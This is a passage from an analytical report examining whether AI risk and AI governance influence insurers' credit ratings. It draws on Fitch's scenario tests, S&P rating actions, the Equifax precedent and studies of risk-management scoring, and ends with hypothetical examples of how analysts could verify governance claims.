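A Fitch analysis from October 2026 found limited or no rating impact in about 86% of cases. Beinsure reports that Fitch tested 107 sub-sectors, including companies, financial institutions, infrastructure and structured finance, against three adverse scenarios over five years. Fitch gave each scenario a 10% to 20% chance of happening in that time.

In the disruption scenario, AI weakens established companies faster than they can adapt. In the over-investment scenario, AI earns less than expected and investors cut back funding. In the asset-impairment scenario, loans to and investments in businesses affected by AI lose value.

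If the three scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one happening within five years would be between 27% and 49%. They probably aren't independent. The disruption scenario requires AI to be useful, and the over-investment scenario requires it to be unprofitable. Both could still happen together if competition made AI so cheap that it replaced brokers without earning much for the companies that built it.

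Fitch summarised the results as scores:

| Score | Possible effect under an adverse scenario | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Downgrade of one or more notches | Business process outsourcing |
| 60 | Downgrade of one or more notches | Insurance brokers, IT services |
| 40 | Downgrade of one notch | Retail banks, private wealth firms |

The 86% are the sub-sectors that scored 40 or below. Randall (2026) explains in *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks* that a score of 40, though classed as "limited", still signals a possible one-notch downgrade. Beinsure's description of insurance as insulated suggests that insurers scored 40 or lower. A one-notch downgrade would matter little to most of them, but a reinsurer rated A- could lose a lot of business if its customers require at least that rating.

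Fitch's result and Morningstar DBRS's warning mostly concern different questions. Fitch asked whether AI could push down ratings across a whole sub-sector, while Morningstar DBRS warned about differences between insurers. Suppose AI lowers the ratings of two insurers in a market of ten by one notch and raises those of two others by one notch. The average rating stays the same, so the sector looks insulated, but policyholders and lenders of the two downgraded insurers face more credit risk.

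The two overlap in the disruption scenario, which is about companies that adapt too slowly. If most insurers were at risk of being left behind by AI, that scenario should have produced a higher score for them. The test is therefore modest evidence against a strong form of the warning to insurers that are slow to adopt AI. The scenarios don't cover weak governance, so the test isn't evidence against that warning.

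Fitch's view from the spring fits less well with Bolivar's phrase "the central credit issue". According to TechNode Global, Fitch wrote that AI was "not considered a near-term rating driver" for financial institutions, whose credit still depended mainly on traditional considerations. In April, The Star's *The AI finance revolution* (2026) likewise reported that Fitch saw limited immediate implications for credit. But Fitch agreed with Dreff and colleagues that AI would increase operational risk.

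Part of Fitch's reasoning may already be out of date. Fitch said most uses of AI were still at the proof-of-concept stage, but by October most insurers and brokers had AI in production, according to the Moody's survey that Recamara reported. More use creates more opportunities for both savings and mistakes, but it doesn't by itself make AI as important as reserves or catastrophe losses.

Fitch also uses a wider definition of AI risk, which according to Investment Executive includes losses from lending to and insuring AI infrastructure. Carrier Management described Fitch's July warning about a fall in the AI market as the bluntest from any major rating agency. Fitch therefore takes AI seriously as a credit risk, but its main concerns are largely outside an insurer's own AI governance.

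In March 2026, S&P didn't expect a wave of downgrades even among software companies, whose products AI may replace directly. It expected AI's effect on them to be gradual and to vary by company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026).

### Has AI changed an insurer's rating?

S&P's reinsurance report lists eight rating actions between late August 2025 and July 2026. It attributes them mainly to stronger capital, better earnings and lower exposure to catastrophes. For African Re, it also mentions how well the company manages currency risk. It doesn't cite AI as a reason for any of the eight.

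S&P attributed its upgrades of some of the largest insurance groups, including AXA, AIG and QBE, to robust earnings, and mentioned AI only as a tool the insurers were using, according to Mixides (2026), in *Global multiline insurers' earnings near peak levels in 2025*.

S&P seems to have been able to explain its recent decisions without AI, which would be surprising if AI governance were already the most important influence on ratings. AI may still have affected some ratings, for example by contributing to higher earnings without S&P naming it. Also, all eight reasons in the reinsurance report are favourable, and an agency would be more likely to name AI after an expensive failure.

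One of the eight is relevant to governance more generally. In June 2026, S&P gave Toa Re, a Japanese reinsurer, a positive outlook on its A rating, citing "enhanced risk control frameworks" and improving operating performance. Better controls can therefore help an insurer's rating prospects, at least when its results are improving too. Excellent AI governance might help in the same way, although S&P would probably treat it as one part of the insurer's risk management.

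A technology failure has led a rating agency to change a company's outlook before. In September 2017 Equifax, an American company that keeps consumer credit records, disclosed that hackers had stolen data on about 147 million people. The hackers had exploited a known software flaw that the company had failed to fix. In May 2019, Moody's changed its outlook for Equifax from stable to negative because of the breach.

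By then Equifax had recorded a $690 million charge for the legal consequences, more than twice its 2018 profit. A charge of the same relative size at UnitedHealth would be about $33 billion. Moody's acted 20 months after the disclosure, when much of the cost was already in the accounts. The case shows that an agency will cite a failure of technology governance as a reason for acting, but it gives little reason to expect the agency to spot the weakness beforehand.

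### Can an agency measure governance?

S&P has tried to measure something similar. In 2005 it began scoring insurers' enterprise risk management (how an insurer manages all its risks together) as a separate part of its ratings. Researchers later used these scores to test whether insurers with better risk management performed better.

*Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2011) compared S&P's risk management scores with insurers' market value. It found some evidence that value rose with the score up to the middle of the scale, but insurers with the top grades were worth no more than those just below them. S&P's analysts may have been unable to tell good risk management from excellent, or excellent risk management may not be worth its extra cost to shareholders.

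Baxter, Bedard and colleagues (2013), in *Enterprise Risk Management Program Quality*, studied banks as well as insurers around the financial crisis. Companies with higher scores had better accounting results. Their shares did no better than others before or during the market collapse, but did better in the recovery. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a governance score as a warning of disaster. But share prices and profits are indirect measures of what creditors care about, and neither study directly tested whether low scores predicted unexpected losses.

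AI governance may be harder to score than risk management in general. Analysts can compare an insurer's catastrophe estimates with its actual losses after a storm, but they have no public record of the claims its software wrongly refused, so they have to rely largely on what the insurer tells them.

According to *Industry's major players share AI tactics*, S&P published statements from the Australian insurers IAG, Suncorp and QBE about how they limit the risks of AI. Suncorp's chief technology officer told S&P that AI governance was embedded in the company's risk management and covered matters such as ethics and cybersecurity. That may well be true, but a badly governed insurer could give the same answer.

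Analysts may also be speaking to the wrong people. In the BlackRock survey described by Insurance Business, top executives were much more optimistic about AI's progress than the managers just below them, so analysts who meet only top executives will hear the more optimistic account. They could ask the head of claims to describe the last time employees overruled the software.

Insurers are also less confident when asked about an outside check. In AM Best's survey, 63% of respondents had a formal AI policy and 47% said they had robust governance processes, Risk & Insurance reported. But in Grant Thornton's survey, only 24% of insurance executives were very confident that they could pass an independent review of their AI governance within 90 days, according to Insurance Journal. The gap is a reason not to take "robust" at face value, although the surveys had different respondents and a well-governed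 insurer might need more than 90 days to collect its records.

Morningstar DBRS doesn't audit what insurers tell it, and how far it investigates depends on the circumstances, according to the notice attached to the commentary by Dreff and colleagues. The notice also limits the agency's liability to a user, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 or what that user paid in the previous 12 months. If the agency overrates an insurer's governance, damage to its reputation is therefore a bigger risk than a lawsuit.

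How much an analyst learns depends on the evidence she asks for. Suppose that 20 of 100 insurers have weak AI governance, and she accepts any insurer that can produce a particular document:

| Evidence she accepts | Well-governed insurers accepted | Weakly governed insurers accepted | Share of accepted insurers that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document required | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| A written AI framework | 80 | 14 | 15% |
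| Two years of monthly test results | 72 | 4 | 5% |

The numbers are hypothetical. Fewer weak insurers pass the stricter test, but eight well-governed insurers fail it, perhaps because they are small or started using AI only last year. An agency that lowered their grades for failing would be penalizing them for missing paperwork.

### Can insurers learn to please the agency?

Once insurers know what an agency asks for, some will prepare the evidence without improving their governance. If ten more of the weak insurers in the example start reporting monthly tests, but test their software only on easy claims, the analyst will accept 14 weak insurers and 72 good ones. Then 16% of the insurers she accepts are weak, so her strict test is no more useful than asking for a written framework.

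An agency can reply that its standards change. Ben Diaz-Clegg, an associate director at AM Best, said the agency expects insurers to keep improving their risk management as markets and regulations develop (AM Best's *EMEA Ratings Benchmarking Shows Improving Credit Quality*). So an insurer can't satisfy AM Best for long with a document it wrote three years ago. Changing standards make it harder to satisfy an agency with documents, but an insurer that is good at preparing them can update them every year.

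Preparing for the agency can also be useful. An insurer that starts testing its claims software every month only because an analyst will ask for the results may still find errors it would otherwise have missed. The harm comes from evidence that an insurer can produce without doing the work.

An analyst can make that harder by choosing for herself what to examine. She could pick one AI system from the insurer's inventory and one month from the past two years, then ask for the test results, the claims behind them and a record of what the insurer changed afterwards. An insurer that tests its software properly should have these on file, but one that has only prepared a presentation would have to invent them, which is riskier than exaggerating in a meeting.
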